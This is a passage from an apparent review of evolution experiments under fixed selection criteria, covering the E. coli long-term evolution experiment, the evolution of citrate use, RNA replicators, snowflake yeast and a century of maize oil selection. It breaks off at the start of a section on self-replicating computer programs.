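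*A dynamical limit to evolutionary adaptation* also takes harmful mutations into account. In its model, diminishing returns weaken the beneficial mutations until they no longer outweigh the harmful ones, and mean fitness stops rising. The fitness data don't rule out such a limit above the level the bacteria have reached so far.

### Disputes over measuring fitness

The LTEE measures fitness as the ratio of the two competitors' doublings. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) call this fitness *per generation*. They recommend fitness *per cycle* instead, which is the difference in how much the two competitors grow from one transfer to the next. The two measures can disagree when evolved cells affect how much their opponents grow.

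A hypothetical flask holds 94 units of glucose, and each competition in it starts with one ancestral cell and one evolved cell. The ancestor needs one unit to make a new cell. The evolved type grows no faster than the ancestor but starts earlier, which gives it one extra doubling. Later it evolves larger cells, which need 2.55 units each, so the glucose runs out sooner.

| | Early evolved type | Later evolved type |
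|---|---|---|
| Doublings by evolved cells | 6 | 5 |
| Doublings by ancestral cells | 5 | 4 |
| Difference (per cycle) | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio (per generation) | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Final evolved and ancestral cells | 64 and 32 | 32 and 16 |
| Final cells if two evolved cells grow alone | 96 | 39 |

Relative fitness rises from 1.20 to 1.25, although the later type is no better at displacing the ancestor. The earlier and later types both end up with twice as many cells as the ancestor. The only difference is that the later type's cells are larger, which leaves less glucose for both competitors.

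The example also shows how a type can win in a shared flask yet yield fewer cells when grown alone. Two ancestral cells growing alone would become 96 cells, while two of the later evolved type would become only 39. Selection in the LTEE doesn't directly favor efficient use of glucose, because the researcher transfers 1% of the liquid however many cells it contains, and any glucose that an efficient cell leaves behind is available to its competitors.

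The yield of the LTEE populations fell, so Fink and Manhart checked whether this could explain the continuing rise in fitness. They reanalysed the competitions against the ancestor over the first 50,000 generations and found the same long-term trend with both measures of fitness. The power law fitted better than the hyperbolic formula with either measure, so the change of measure doesn't overturn the 2013 result.

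However, the power law fit only slightly better. For fitness per generation, it accounted for 70.1% of the variation in the data (R²), and the hyperbolic formula accounted for 68.2%. The original study had reported closer fits because it compared the curves with averages across populations. Because the difference is so small, the power law's success in predicting later generations is better evidence for it than its fit to the earlier ones.

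Fink and Manhart also used a slightly different power law, *w* = 1 + (0.000007*t*)<sup>0.30</sup>. It predicts a fitness of about 2.8 at generation 1,000,000, while the original power law predicts 2.25. This difference is about as large as the one between the forecasts of the original power law and the hyperbolic formula.

The two measures ranked the populations differently at almost every time point. Claims that one population is slightly fitter than another are therefore less certain than the claim that fitness has risen overall.

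A mutation's value can also depend on how common it is. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* tested five beneficial mutations from the early LTEE, alone and in pairs. The measurements showed widespread frequency dependence, although researchers had assumed that these mutations were equally useful at any frequency. A standard competition may therefore give a misleading estimate of how well a new mutation spreads, because it starts with roughly equal numbers of the two types, whereas a new mutation starts in a single cell.

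The starting proportions have also drifted, because researchers mix equal volumes of the two cultures and the evolved cultures, now less dense, contribute fewer cells. Lenski and colleagues argue that interactions between contemporaries are unlikely to explain the long rise in fitness, because there is no reason to expect an adaptation to immediate neighbours to help systematically against a distant ancestor. They interpret gains against a distant ancestor as better adaptation to the parts of the environment that have stayed the same.

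### Higher fitness without a new ability

The ancestor in the LTEE could already grow on glucose after each transfer, and much of the early improvement came from doing this faster. According to *Bacterial Evolution in High-Osmolarity Environments*, the cells evolved a shorter delay before growth and a higher growth rate during the first 2,000 generations, and the higher growth rate contributed more to fitness.

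A beneficial mutation can be as small as one added DNA letter. *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment* (Stanek, Cooper and Lenski, 2009) reports one such mutation, next to a group of genes involved in building the cell wall. Adding it to the ancestor raised fitness by about 5%. In its original population, the mutation spread between generations 500 and 1,500. None of the other eleven populations had a mutation in the same region even after 20,000 generations, so they must have improved in other ways.

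Dozens of changes like this could produce the whole fitness curve without giving the bacteria any new capability. One new ability could also raise fitness by 5%, and the curve would look the same. The curve also doesn't show whether the cells can still live on foods other than glucose, because every competition takes place in the medium they evolved in.

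## Abilities gained and lost by the same bacteria

The medium used in the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) has always contained a second possible food, citrate. It holds about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose, and the two molecules have the same number of carbon atoms. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, traces the citrate to Bernard Davis, who added it to a forerunner of this medium in the 1940s because it helped penicillin kill growing bacteria. Citrate helps the cells obtain iron, but *E. coli* can't feed on it when oxygen is present. Microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species.

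On 25 January 2003, Tim Cooper noticed during the daily transfer that the flask holding population Ara−3 was much cloudier than the others, which meant it contained more cells. Contamination had caused every earlier case, so the team discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks it was cloudy again. Its cells could grow on plates where citrate was the only food. They also carried mutations known from earlier samples of Ara−3, so they weren't contaminants. The team later found weak citrate users in a sample from generation 31,500. None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability to grow on citrate by generation 70,000.

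### A silent gene and a captured promoter

*E. coli* can break down citrate once it is inside the cell. It also has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate in and sends succinate out in exchange. But the cell normally uses this gene only when there is no oxygen.

Blount, Barrick and colleagues sequenced 29 clones from Ara−3, each grown from a single cell, in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012). All nine clones that could use citrate had at least two end-to-end copies of a 2,933-letter stretch of DNA that appeared only once in the others.

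The cell reads the genes in this region in the order *citG*, *citT*, *rna*, *rnk*. The copied stretch runs from the end of *citG* to the start of *rnk*, so in the doubled version the start of *rnk* sits just ahead of the second *citT*. This piece of *rnk* includes its *promoter*, the sequence where the cell begins reading the gene. The promoter works when oxygen is present, so the cell now reads on into the second *citT* and makes the transporter in air.

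To test this explanation, the researchers inserted the promoter in front of *citT* in a clone from generation 32,000 that couldn't use citrate. The modified clone could use citrate, but only weakly. After the glucose ran out, it took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate, while in the LTEE the next transfer always comes within 24 hours. The modified clone still had a 1% advantage over its parent in the LTEE medium. With that advantage alone, a single mutant in a population of 30 million would need about 2,500 generations to make up half the population.

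Further mutations made the ability useful. Later citrate users had more copies of the new arrangement, up to nine in one clone. The researchers put this arrangement on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a cell carries in many copies, and added it to a clone that could not use citrate. The clone then switched quickly from glucose to citrate. In Ara−3, strong citrate users took over shortly after generation 33,000, and the population grew several-fold.

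The cells remained imperfectly adapted to their new food. In a later experiment, researchers let citrate users from Ara−3 evolve for 2,500 generations, some with citrate as their only food. According to a summary on the LTEE website, growth on citrate improved rapidly, but many cells died and some populations seemed to lose fitness.

### Replays from the freezer

The long delay has two possible explanations. The necessary mutation might have been extremely rare but equally likely at any time, or earlier mutations might have made it more likely. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, used the frozen samples to test these explanations. They restarted evolution from clones taken at different points in Ara−3's history and looked for new mutants that could use citrate. If earlier mutations didn't matter, old and recent clones should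 have produced them equally often.

They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones sampled in the first 15,000 generations. If the ancestor mutated to use citrate at a rate of 3.6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> per cell division, 8.4 trillion cells should produce about three citrate users, and the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. The true rate is therefore probably lower.

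In all, the replays used 270 clones and produced 17 citrate-using mutants. These came from 13 clones, all from generation 20,000 or later. By then the population had split into three branches, which Blount and his coauthors call C1, C2 and C3. The original citrate users had evolved in C3. The researchers were able to place 205 of the tested clones on the family tree:

| Branch | Clones tested | Clones that produced citrate users |
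|---|---|---|
| Early branch, later extinct | 16 | 0 |
| C1 | 55 | 2 |
| C2 | 97 | 2 |
| C3 | 37 | 8 |

About 22% of the C3 clones produced citrate users, compared with 3% of the clones from C1 and C2 combined. A difference this large would arise by chance about three times in ten thousand. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least two earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely to evolve, one before the three branches separated and another in C3.

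These earlier mutations could have made the DNA rearrangement more likely, or more useful once it happened. The evidence mostly supports the second explanation. With the same plasmid, the ancestor and the clones from C1 and C2 grew slowly and erratically on citrate, while the C3 clone grew well. The new mutants had also switched on *citT* in many ways. Of 19 that the researchers examined, eight had duplications similar to the original one, and six had a mobile piece of DNA inserted near the gene.

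Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory later identified one of the preparatory mutations, in the gene *gltA*. It helped cells grow on acetate, a waste product in the flasks, so selection could favour it for reasons unrelated to citrate. Switching on *citT* was strongly harmful without this mutation, but neutral or slightly beneficial with it. Once the cells were good at using citrate, the *gltA* mutation became harmful, and further mutations in the same gene reversed its effect.

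### Citrate users within weeks

In 1982 Barry Hall obtained citrate-using mutants of another strain of *E. coli*, K-12, in 14 days, while trying to evolve growth on a different substance. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, investigated why citrate use had taken 15 years to evolve in the LTEE. Citrate was the only food in some of their flasks, while others also had just enough glucose or glycerol for about six doublings. They isolated 46 independent citrate users, the fastest after only about 12 generations. They never obtained one from a strain without *citT*.

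One series of flasks closely resembled the LTEE. The medium had the same concentration of citrate, plus a little glucose or glycerol. The researchers also moved the same share of the culture, 1%, to fresh medium, but weekly instead of daily. Within nine weeks, or about 60 generations, citrate users had evolved in 15 of 16 flasks of K-12, 4 of 12 flasks of the standard B strain, and 6 of 12 flasks of the LTEE's own ancestor.

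Five of these last six came from flasks with glycerol, and only one from a flask with glucose, the sugar in the LTEE. Their growth on citrate was also weak, and the researchers stopped the experiment before it improved. Still, the results show that the LTEE's ancestor could take the first step in weeks.

A rough calculation suggests that the long wait between transfers was decisive. Each flask reached about 1.6 billion cells a week, so the ancestor's 12 flasks produced some 170 billion cells in nine weeks. At the mutation rate of 3.6 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, they should have yielded about 0.06 citrate users, but citrate users appeared in six flasks. The gap is large, though part of it could be explained by the media, which differed from those in the replays, and by mutations in starving cells.

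Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, explain the effect of cycle length by proposing that Cit+ evolves in steps. Cells often acquire extra copies of a gene and easily lose them again. In a week-long cycle, cells with extra copies of *citT* have days to multiply, which raises the chance that one copy ends up beside an active promoter. In the LTEE, fresh glucose arrives the next day, before these cells have increased much.

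Van Hofwegen and his coauthors infer that citrate use was rare in the LTEE because of the experiment's conditions. They also conclude that no new gene function evolved and that the citrate users probably aren't a new species. They are right that the transporter already existed, but the ancestor still could not grow on citrate in air.

Lenski replied that he accepted the data but disputed the interpretation. His own group had also obtained citrate users within weeks in some replays, and the LTEE was never designed to find them. He maintains that the outcome in the LTEE depended on earlier mutations. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) add, in the full title of *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, that it was contingent on "maintaining adaptive potential until competition subsides". That makes sense for a mutation that gives a 1% advantage, because early in the LTEE its carriers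 would have had to compete with mutants that had advantages of 5% or more.

Minnich and Hovde reject any role for history and point to a defect in the LTEE's founding strain. A cell loses succinate when it imports citrate. The K-12 strain can take the succinate back up, but the founding strain can't because its *dcuS* gene is missing five DNA letters. A full-strength citrate user therefore needed a second mutation to get around this defect. They estimate the chance of getting both changes at about 1 in 10<sup>14</sup> and say that the LTEE had produced about 10<sup>14</sup> cells by generation 33,000, so we should expect one success by chance. They think all twelve populations would probably have quickly become citrate users if Lenski had started with K-12.

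The defect probably slowed the LTEE down, but the calculation is unconvincing. Multiplying the two probabilities makes sense only if both changes must occur before selection can favour either. But Ara−3 already contained weak citrate users at generation 31,500. Of two citrate-using clones from generation 33,000, only one had the mutation that restored succinate uptake, and the clone without it grew better on citrate. The estimate is also the same for early and late cells, so it doesn't explain why only late clones produced citrate users in the replays.

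The experimental results on the two sides are compatible. *E. coli* evolves citrate use easily on a weekly schedule but with difficulty on a daily one, where evolving it depended on which mutations a lineage already had. The criterion is the same on both schedules, but a crude version of the ability is more useful on the weekly one. A cell that needs 60 hours to start growing on citrate gets no growth from it in a one-day cycle, but could feed on it for about four days in a one-week cycle.

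When a criterion rewards an ability only once it works well, the first steps therefore depend on chance, or on mutations that spread for some other reason, as the one in *gltA* did. Rewarding crude versions as well can make the process far faster, but somebody has to know which ability they want. Van Hofwegen and his coauthors chose citrate use in advance, whereas nobody running the LTEE was selecting for it.

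### Lineages that live on each other's waste

The two long-coexisting lineages, one better at using glucose and the other at using acetate, arose in population Ara−2 before generation 6,000. Blount calls the glucose specialists L and the others S, after their large and small colonies. S cells survive better than L cells after the glucose runs out, partly because they scavenge what dead L cells release.

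Each type does best when it is rare, which keeps either from eliminating the other. Suppose every L cell leaves behind one unit of food that only S cells can eat. With 90 L cells and 10 S cells, each S cell gets 9 units. With 10 L cells and 90 S cells, each S cell gets about 0.11 units. An S cell in the first flask therefore gets 81 times as much of this food as one in the second, even though their genes and the medium are the same.

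When some cells in Ara−3 evolved the ability to use citrate, they created an opportunity for other cells to evolve a new ability too. The citrate users' transporter releases succinate and similar molecules as it brings in citrate. Cells that couldn't use citrate survived as a minority, partly because they were better at using glucose, and then evolved the ability to feed on the released molecules. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (Turner, Blount and colleagues, 2023) describes this as *cross-feeding*.

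The minority died out between generations 43,500 and 44,000, but this may have been an accident. Researchers restarted the population 20 times from a sample frozen 500 generations before the extinction, and the minority survived the next 500 generations every time.

Such coexistence is common. Benjamin Good and colleagues (2017) sequenced DNA from whole samples of all twelve populations, taken every 500 generations up to generation 60,000. They found that in most populations, lineages came to coexist for long periods and each lineage kept evolving. McDonald (2019), in *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, calls the evolution of coexisting types one of the field's more surprising findings, because most of these experiments use simple media and start from a single strain.

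McDonald describes the cause as *eco-evolutionary feedback*. As cells evolve, they consume food at different rates and release different waste, which changes the selection pressures on their descendants. He suggests this could be one reason evolution continues for so long in these experiments. The cells start in the same medium each day, but they change it as they grow. Ongoing evolution in the LTEE is therefore weak evidence about criteria that score each candidate separately, where no candidate can create a task for another.

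### What the bacteria lost

Better growth on glucose doesn't guarantee better growth on other nutrients. After 2,000 generations, the populations had improved by similar amounts on glucose, but their changes in fitness on the sugars maltose and lactose varied about a hundred times as much. All twelve populations lost the ability to grow on ribose, another sugar. Traits unrelated to food also changed, including resistance to certain viruses, although the flasks contained no viruses.

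Such losses have two main explanations. In a *trade-off*, the mutation that improves growth on glucose also damages another ability. For example, one mutation that made cells fitter in the flasks also made them more sensitive to high salt or sugar concentrations and less able to survive long periods without food. In *mutation accumulation*, mutations that disable an unused ability build up by chance because selection doesn't remove them.

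Suppose a mutation disables a particular unused ability in one cell division in a million. Over 20,000 generations, a cell's line of descent has a 2% chance of losing the ability, and the chance that all twelve populations lose it is negligible. With a mutation rate 100 times as high, the chance for each population rises to 86%. If mutation accumulation causes the losses, populations with high mutation rates should therefore lose far more abilities than the others, and the same loss should rarely occur in all twelve.

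The loss of the ability to use ribose is an exception to this pattern. All twelve populations lost it, partly because a mobile piece of DNA next to the ribose genes deletes them unusually often, and partly because cells without the genes have a slight advantage in the LTEE medium.

In 2000 Vaughn Cooper and Lenski examined the populations' use of many nutrients over the first 20,000 generations and found widespread decay. They favoured the trade-off explanation because most losses had occurred early, when beneficial mutations were spreading fastest, and because the populations with high mutation rates had not lost significantly more than the others.

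In 2014, Nicholas Leiby and Christopher Marx reached the opposite conclusion. The earlier study had measured respiration to infer which nutrients cells could use. Leiby and Marx measured growth directly, after 50,000 generations, and found far fewer losses, and even improved growth on several nutrients. Because populations with high mutation rates now showed significantly more declines, Leiby and Marx attributed most of the losses to mutation accumulation.

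Direct measurements of growth are better evidence of whether cells can live on a nutrient, so the losses were probably smaller than they first seemed. The extra 30,000 generations may also have made the effect of high mutation rates easier to detect. If mutation accumulation is the main cause of the losses, cells can improve on glucose without losing the ability to use other nutrients. But selection doesn't preserve an ability that the criterion never tests, so mutations can keep damaging it for as long as the experiment runs.

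### One new food in twelve populations

The most visible changes are very unevenly distributed among the twelve populations:

| Change | Populations |
|---|---|
| Better growth on glucose | 12 |
| Loss of growth on ribose | 12 |
| Greatly increased mutation rate | 6 |
| Strong growth on citrate in air | 1 |

After 70,000 generations in each of the twelve populations, or 840,000 in total, only one population had clearly evolved the ability to use a major new food. The true number of new capabilities may be higher. The team noticed citrate use only when it made a flask cloudy, so they could easily have missed a new ability that added few cells. Leiby and Marx found several possible examples, in which some evolved populations grew well on organic acids on which the ancestor barely grew. The ability to live on another lineage's waste could also count, though it is often hard to tell whether this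 is a new ability or an improved one.

The flasks also offered few opportunities, because Lenski meant glucose to be the cells' only food. The large supply of citrate was left over from Davis's work with penicillin. Without it, Ara−3 could have carried the same mutations and rearranged DNA, but the rearrangement would have given the cells no new food.

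## Molecules, yeast and crops selected on one trait

Selection in the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) acts on everything that affects how many descendants a cell leaves in the next flask. Other researchers have selected on narrower traits, such as how fast yeast sinks or how much oil a maize kernel contains. The cases below also include LTEE bacteria that researchers moved to a medium with a different shortage.

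| What evolved | What the criterion favoured | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Virus RNA with a supplied copying enzyme | Fast copying | 75 reactions, under 14 hours |
| RNA that encodes its own copying enzyme | Multiplying faster than a fivefold dilution | 240 rounds, 1,200 hours |
| Yeast | Fast settling | 1,000 days, about 5,000 generations |
| Maize | High or low oil or protein | More than 100 generations, one a year |
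| *E. coli* short of nitrogen | Growth between daily dilutions | 151 days, 1,000 generations |

### Spiegelman's shrinking RNA

The virus Qβ infects bacteria. An enzyme called a *replicase* copies its genome, a strand of RNA about 3,600 letters long. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to this RNA if it only had to multiply as fast as possible. They mixed it with purified replicase and the building blocks of RNA, waited 20 minutes, and moved 8% of the mixture to a fresh tube. Every tube contained replicase and no bacteria, so the RNA no longer had to encode the enzyme or anything else the virus needs to infect a cell.

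The tubes stopped producing infectious RNA after the fourth transfer. By the ninth, the full-length molecule had disappeared, and by the 74th, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. The replicase copied letters 2.6 times as fast from the final RNA as from the original. Each molecule needed only 17% as many letters, so new molecules formed about 15 times as fast (2.6/0.17). Shortening alone would explain only a sixfold increase. Mills and colleagues inferred that the RNA had also come to interact more efficiently with the replicase.

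The replicase can't complete a copy of a random fragment, so selection favoured only shorter RNAs that the replicase could still copy. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that the final RNA had lost all three of its genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises. Shortening also occurred in the 1990s with different enzymes and a 220-letter piece of the HIV genome. Molecules of 48 and 54 letters appeared within two transfers and displaced the original over the next thirty.

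The criterion in the 1967 experiment was not completely fixed. The researchers cut the time between transfers from 20 minutes to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5, to keep favouring the fastest molecules.

Other changes in conditions produced improvements that did not depend on length. Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, reduced CTP, one of RNA's four building blocks, to 2% and then 1% of its normal concentration. At 1%, an RNA selected under normal conditions doubled in 1.81 minutes, while one selected under the shortage, with almost the same length and composition, doubled in 1.16 minutes.

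The RNA selected under this shortage also copied faster when any of the other three building blocks was scarce. The improvement therefore carried over to conditions it had not been selected under, but only to closely related ones. Levisohn and Spiegelman suggested that the RNA's altered shape might help the replicase use scarce building blocks in general.

They also selected for resistance to a drug that slows copying. The doubling time with the drug fell from 4.1 minutes to 2.0, while both the old and the new variant doubled in 1.0 minute without it. The old variant could already multiply with the drug present, so this was an improvement rather than a new capability.

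### RNA that must encode its own replicase

In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) used an RNA that carries the gene for the main part of the Qβ replicase. They supplied the *E. coli* machinery for making proteins, but the RNA had to provide the gene. The RNA multiplied for five hours in tiny water droplets suspended in oil. The researchers then diluted the droplets fivefold with fresh ones and stirred them so that they fused and divided.

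RNA shortened in this experiment too. Copying errors sometimes deleted the replicase gene, leaving a *parasite* that could multiply only by using the replicase encoded by another RNA, its host. The most common parasites in the second half of the experiment were about 500 letters long, compared with about 2,000 for the hosts. Unlike Spiegelman's short RNA, the parasites couldn't completely replace the longer molecules, because without hosts there would be no replicase.

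By round 120 there were two main host lineages, each copying itself, and a parasite that relied on one of them. By round 228 there were three host lineages and two parasite lineages. One host's replicase could copy all five lineages. One parasite depended on that host, while the other could use the replicase of any of the three.

Until about round 190, the share of each host lineage swung widely, sometimes from undetectable to almost 100%. After that, all five lineages persisted together. Mizuuchi and colleagues then isolated one RNA from each lineage and grew the five together. Four survived for at least 22 rounds, but one host soon disappeared. It may have depended on another RNA that the researchers had not isolated.

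The surviving types supported one another indirectly. In a simulation, removing any of the four tended to eliminate at least one other. For example, removing the parasite that could use any host allowed one host to outcompete another, and the second parasite died out because it depended on the losing host. The researchers confirmed only one of these effects in the laboratory, because in the other three experiments the removed RNA soon reappeared, probably through contamination or new mutations.

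Two more runs also produced several coexisting hosts and parasites, but they aren't fully independent replications because both started from the main experiment's population at about round 75.

The population became more elaborate, but its individual molecules changed much less. Every host still carried one gene, and the parasites had lost theirs. One host lineage could now use another's replicase. This was the clearest new ability, and the researchers had not detected it at round 120.

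*Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes* (Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi, 2023) reports a case in which the molecules grew longer. The researchers started with two interdependent RNAs, one encoding the replicase and the other encoding an enzyme that makes CTP. Some of these joined end to end into an RNA that carried both genes.

An RNA that joins the two genes is longer and takes more time to copy, but it keeps them together. Suppose the genes are on separate RNAs, each averaging one copy per ten droplets. About 9.5% of droplets then contain a given RNA, but only 0.9% contain both. If a joined RNA were equally common, about 9.5% of droplets would contain both genes.

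Some of the joined RNA's mutations differed from those in the separate RNAs, which suggests that it had persisted as its own lineage for some time. After 79 rounds, it was still less than a tenth as common as either separate RNA, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have taken over.

The fixed procedure also failed in this experiment. When the RNA became concentrated, the researchers usually raised the dilution to a hundredfold for a few rounds to stop parasites from spreading. In a control run without this adjustment, parasites multiplied and both useful RNAs fell to undetectable levels.

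Droplets help because a parasite can exploit only the hosts in its own droplet. In *Darwinian Evolution of Self-Replicating DNA in a Synthetic Protocell*, DNA replicators adapted within ten rounds inside small compartments but went extinct in an undivided mixture, apparently because of parasites. Researchers later moved part of the diversified RNA population from the droplet experiments into an automated flow reactor, where it died out. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) attributes the extinction to mixing.

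Parasites can also make coexistence easier. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* reports that a host with a parasite, or two hosts with a parasite, can persist under a wider range of replication rates than the other small networks tested. Together, these results suggest that parasites can promote diversity when compartments limit their spread, but can destroy the population otherwise.

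### Snowflake yeast

In 2012 William Ratcliff, Michael Travisano and colleagues reported selecting baker's yeast for fast settling. They let each culture stand, then transferred only the cells near the bottom of the tube. Within 60 days, all ten populations had evolved branching clusters, which the researchers called *snowflake yeast*.

Clusters sink faster than single cells because a small sphere's settling speed rises with the square of its diameter. At the same density, a sphere ten times as wide sinks a hundred times as fast. Snowflake clusters are neither solid nor perfectly round, so they gain less speed from their size, but larger ones still sink faster.

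The first step towards these clusters was a loss of function. Yeast cells normally separate after dividing, but disabling a single gene, *ACE2*, can keep them attached. New cells then form branches, which press against one another as they grow until a connection breaks and a piece splits off as a new cluster. This breakage limits the size of the clusters.

In 2023 Ozan Bozdag, Ratcliff and colleagues reported a longer experiment, with 600 daily rounds of selection, that showed how the yeast could overcome this limit. In yeast that grew without using oxygen, the clusters became about 20,000 times larger, visible to the naked eye, and about 10,000 times tougher. Their cells had become longer, which at first reduced the pressure inside the clusters. Later, the long branches became entangled, so a cluster could hold together even after many connections between its cells had broken.

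Yeast that competed for scarce oxygen became only about six times larger under the same selection for settling. Sinking faster was just as beneficial for these yeast, but being large slowed their growth more. Oxygen doesn't reach far into a cluster, so a larger cluster contains more cells that grow slowly.

In 2025 Kai Tong, Ratcliff and colleagues reported that the yeast had also duplicated its entire genome. Its ancestors had two sets of chromosomes. Cells with four sets appeared within the first 50 days and persisted for another 950 days in ten populations. Extra sets often disappear in laboratory evolution, but here they made the cells larger and longer, which made the clusters larger. The extra sets also made it easier for cells to gain or lose individual chromosomes, and some of these changes helped the clusters reach visible size.

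The genome duplication helped the yeast settle faster and immediately increased cell size. It isn't a new capability, although it opened further routes for evolution. Entanglement is a stronger candidate, because the ancestor lived as single cells and couldn't form a body that survives internal breaks. In Taylor's terms, a larger cluster is an exploratory novelty, while a cluster held together by entangled branches is at least expansive, because describing it requires a feature the ancestor lacked.

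All of these changes still contributed to the trait the researchers selected for. A new structure can therefore evolve under one simple criterion, but we can't tell from this whether the yeast became better at anything unrelated to cluster size.

### A century of maize

In 1896 Cyril Hopkins of the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the composition of its kernels, starting with 163 ears of a variety called Burr's White. Each generation, he and his successors measured the kernels and planted seed from the most extreme ears, creating separate lines for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein.

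Over about a hundred generations, oil in the high-oil line rose from about 5% of the kernel to about 20%, and protein in the high-protein line rose from about 11% to about 30%. Both lines were still responding to selection after a century.

In the low lines, by contrast, protein levelled off at around 5%, and oil fell below 1%. Oil content can't fall below zero, and kernels need some oil to produce healthy seedlings. After nearly 90 generations, the breeders stopped selecting in the low-oil line because so little oil remained that they could not select effectively for less.

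Most microbial experiments start from a single clone, so nearly all their variation comes from new mutations. The maize ears already differed genetically when their experiment began, and McDonald calls such differences *standing variation*. Sex lets plants combine useful variants from different ancestors.

Selection on standing variation, the genetic differences already present in a population, can take that population far beyond its founders. Suppose 100 genes affect oil content, each plant carries two copies of every gene, and one copy in five is a version that raises oil. The average plant then has 40 oil-raising copies out of 200, and fewer than one plant in a thousand has more than 60. Repeatedly crossing the best plants could eventually produce one with all 200, without any new mutation.

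After 48 generations, the Illinois breeders began selecting part of each line in the opposite direction to test whether the lines still contained useful variation. All four lines responded, so they had not run out of genetic variation, even where further progress in the original direction was difficult.

New mutations probably contributed more as the experiment went on. Only a small number of ears supplied the seed for each generation, so variants disappeared by chance. If each generation had descended from 20 randomly mating plants, chance would have removed one fortieth of the remaining variation per generation, leaving only about 8% after 100 generations, even before counting losses from selection. The geneticist Peter Keightley and others have therefore argued that mutation helped sustain the later response, but its contribution can't be measured from the selection records alone.

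The high lines' scores keep rising, but this isn't a new capability, since maize kernels already contained oil and protein before Hopkins began. The experiment also doesn't show that selection improved the crop overall, and the extreme lines yield poorly compared with commercial maize.

### Bacteria moved from scarce sugar to scarce nitrogen

The maize lines responded when the breeders reversed the direction of selection. Donofrio, Blasius and colleagues (2026), in *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history*, instead changed the nutrient supply for some bacteria from the LTEE. They started 24 populations from six clones, the LTEE's ancestor and one clone from each of five populations at generation 50,000. Half of the new populations grew in the usual medium, where glucose is scarce. The other half received ten times as much glucose but only a fiftieth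 as much ammonium sulfate, their source of nitrogen.

After 1,000 generations, fitness in the nitrogen-limited medium had risen by an average of 56%. In the LTEE, a gain of that size took at least 20,000 generations. The researchers couldn't measure fitness directly in two of the twelve nitrogen-limited populations, but indirect evidence suggests that they improved too.

The populations in the usual medium showed no significant gain, but this result combines two very different groups:

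| Starting clones | Populations | Average fitness gain in the usual medium |
|---|---|---|
| LTEE clones from generation 50,000 | 10 | 3% |
| LTEE ancestor | 2 | 27% |

The ancestor's descendants improved quickly because they were new to the medium, while the other ten populations had already had 50,000 generations to adapt to it. The small gain in those ten doesn't show that they had reached a limit. The power law fitted to the LTEE predicts a gain of only about 0.2% over their next 1,000 generations. The measurements were much too imprecise to detect that, because the adapted bacteria outcompeted the reference strain so strongly that few of its colonies remained to count.

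The comparison shows that the bacteria could still evolve after long adaptation to one criterion. Their slow progress in the usual medium must be largely due to a shortage of large improvements there. The difference between 56% and 3% isn't a precise measure of this effect, because the nitrogen-limited medium may have offered larger gains to any strain. Even the ancestor's descendants gained only 27% in the usual medium.

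Success still meant leaving more descendants by the next transfer, but the scarce resource had changed. The starting clones could already grow in the new medium, so the 56% gain is evidence that an existing ability improved, not that a new one appeared.

Donofrio and colleagues designed the experiment to study resistance to antibiotics, which the bacteria never encountered during the 1,000 generations. Although fitness gains differed between the two media, the researchers found no significant difference in resistance to the four antibiotics they tested. They hadn't measured the starting clones' resistance, so they couldn't tell whether it had stayed the same or changed equally in both media.

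### Why the outcomes differ

Organisms are likely to become simpler when something outside them supplies what their genes used to provide, and keeping those genes is a disadvantage. Spiegelman's RNA could lose its genes because the researchers added replicase to every tube. In the droplets, some RNA had to keep the replicase gene, so shortened molecules could survive only alongside complete ones. The experiments also used different starting RNAs and conditions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of this requirement.

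A plateau can mean that the selected trait has reached a physical limit, as in the low-oil maize, or that the disadvantages of further gains outweigh the benefits, as in the yeast that needed oxygen. It doesn't necessarily mean that the population has run out of variation.

How elaborate the results become seems to depend on what further improvement requires. Maize could accumulate more oil by combining genetic variants that affected an existing process. Larger yeast clusters kept breaking, so selection for size favoured a structure that held them together. In the RNA experiment, the hosts and parasites themselves created new ways to succeed, even though the researchers kept the same procedure.

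Of these cases, the yeast is the strongest evidence that selection on a simple physical criterion can produce a new structure without parasites or a deliberately changing goal. Selection could reach this structure because longer cells were already an advantage before the branches became entangled.

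## Self-replicating and evolved computer programs under fixed rewards

*Digital organisms* are computer programs that copy themselves. Researchers can record every mutation as they evolve, which nobody did for the yeast that evolved entangled clusters. A program's instructions are its genome. Some of these instructions copy the whole genome, one instruction at a time, into free memory, where the copy runs as a separate program. Occasional copying errors make offspring differ from their parents.

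Programs running on the same computer share a limited amount of processor time. If one program copies itself in 400 steps, another takes 800, and both get equal time, the first will make twice as many copies. Selection therefore occurs even if nobody scores the programs.

### Tierra: no reward except replication

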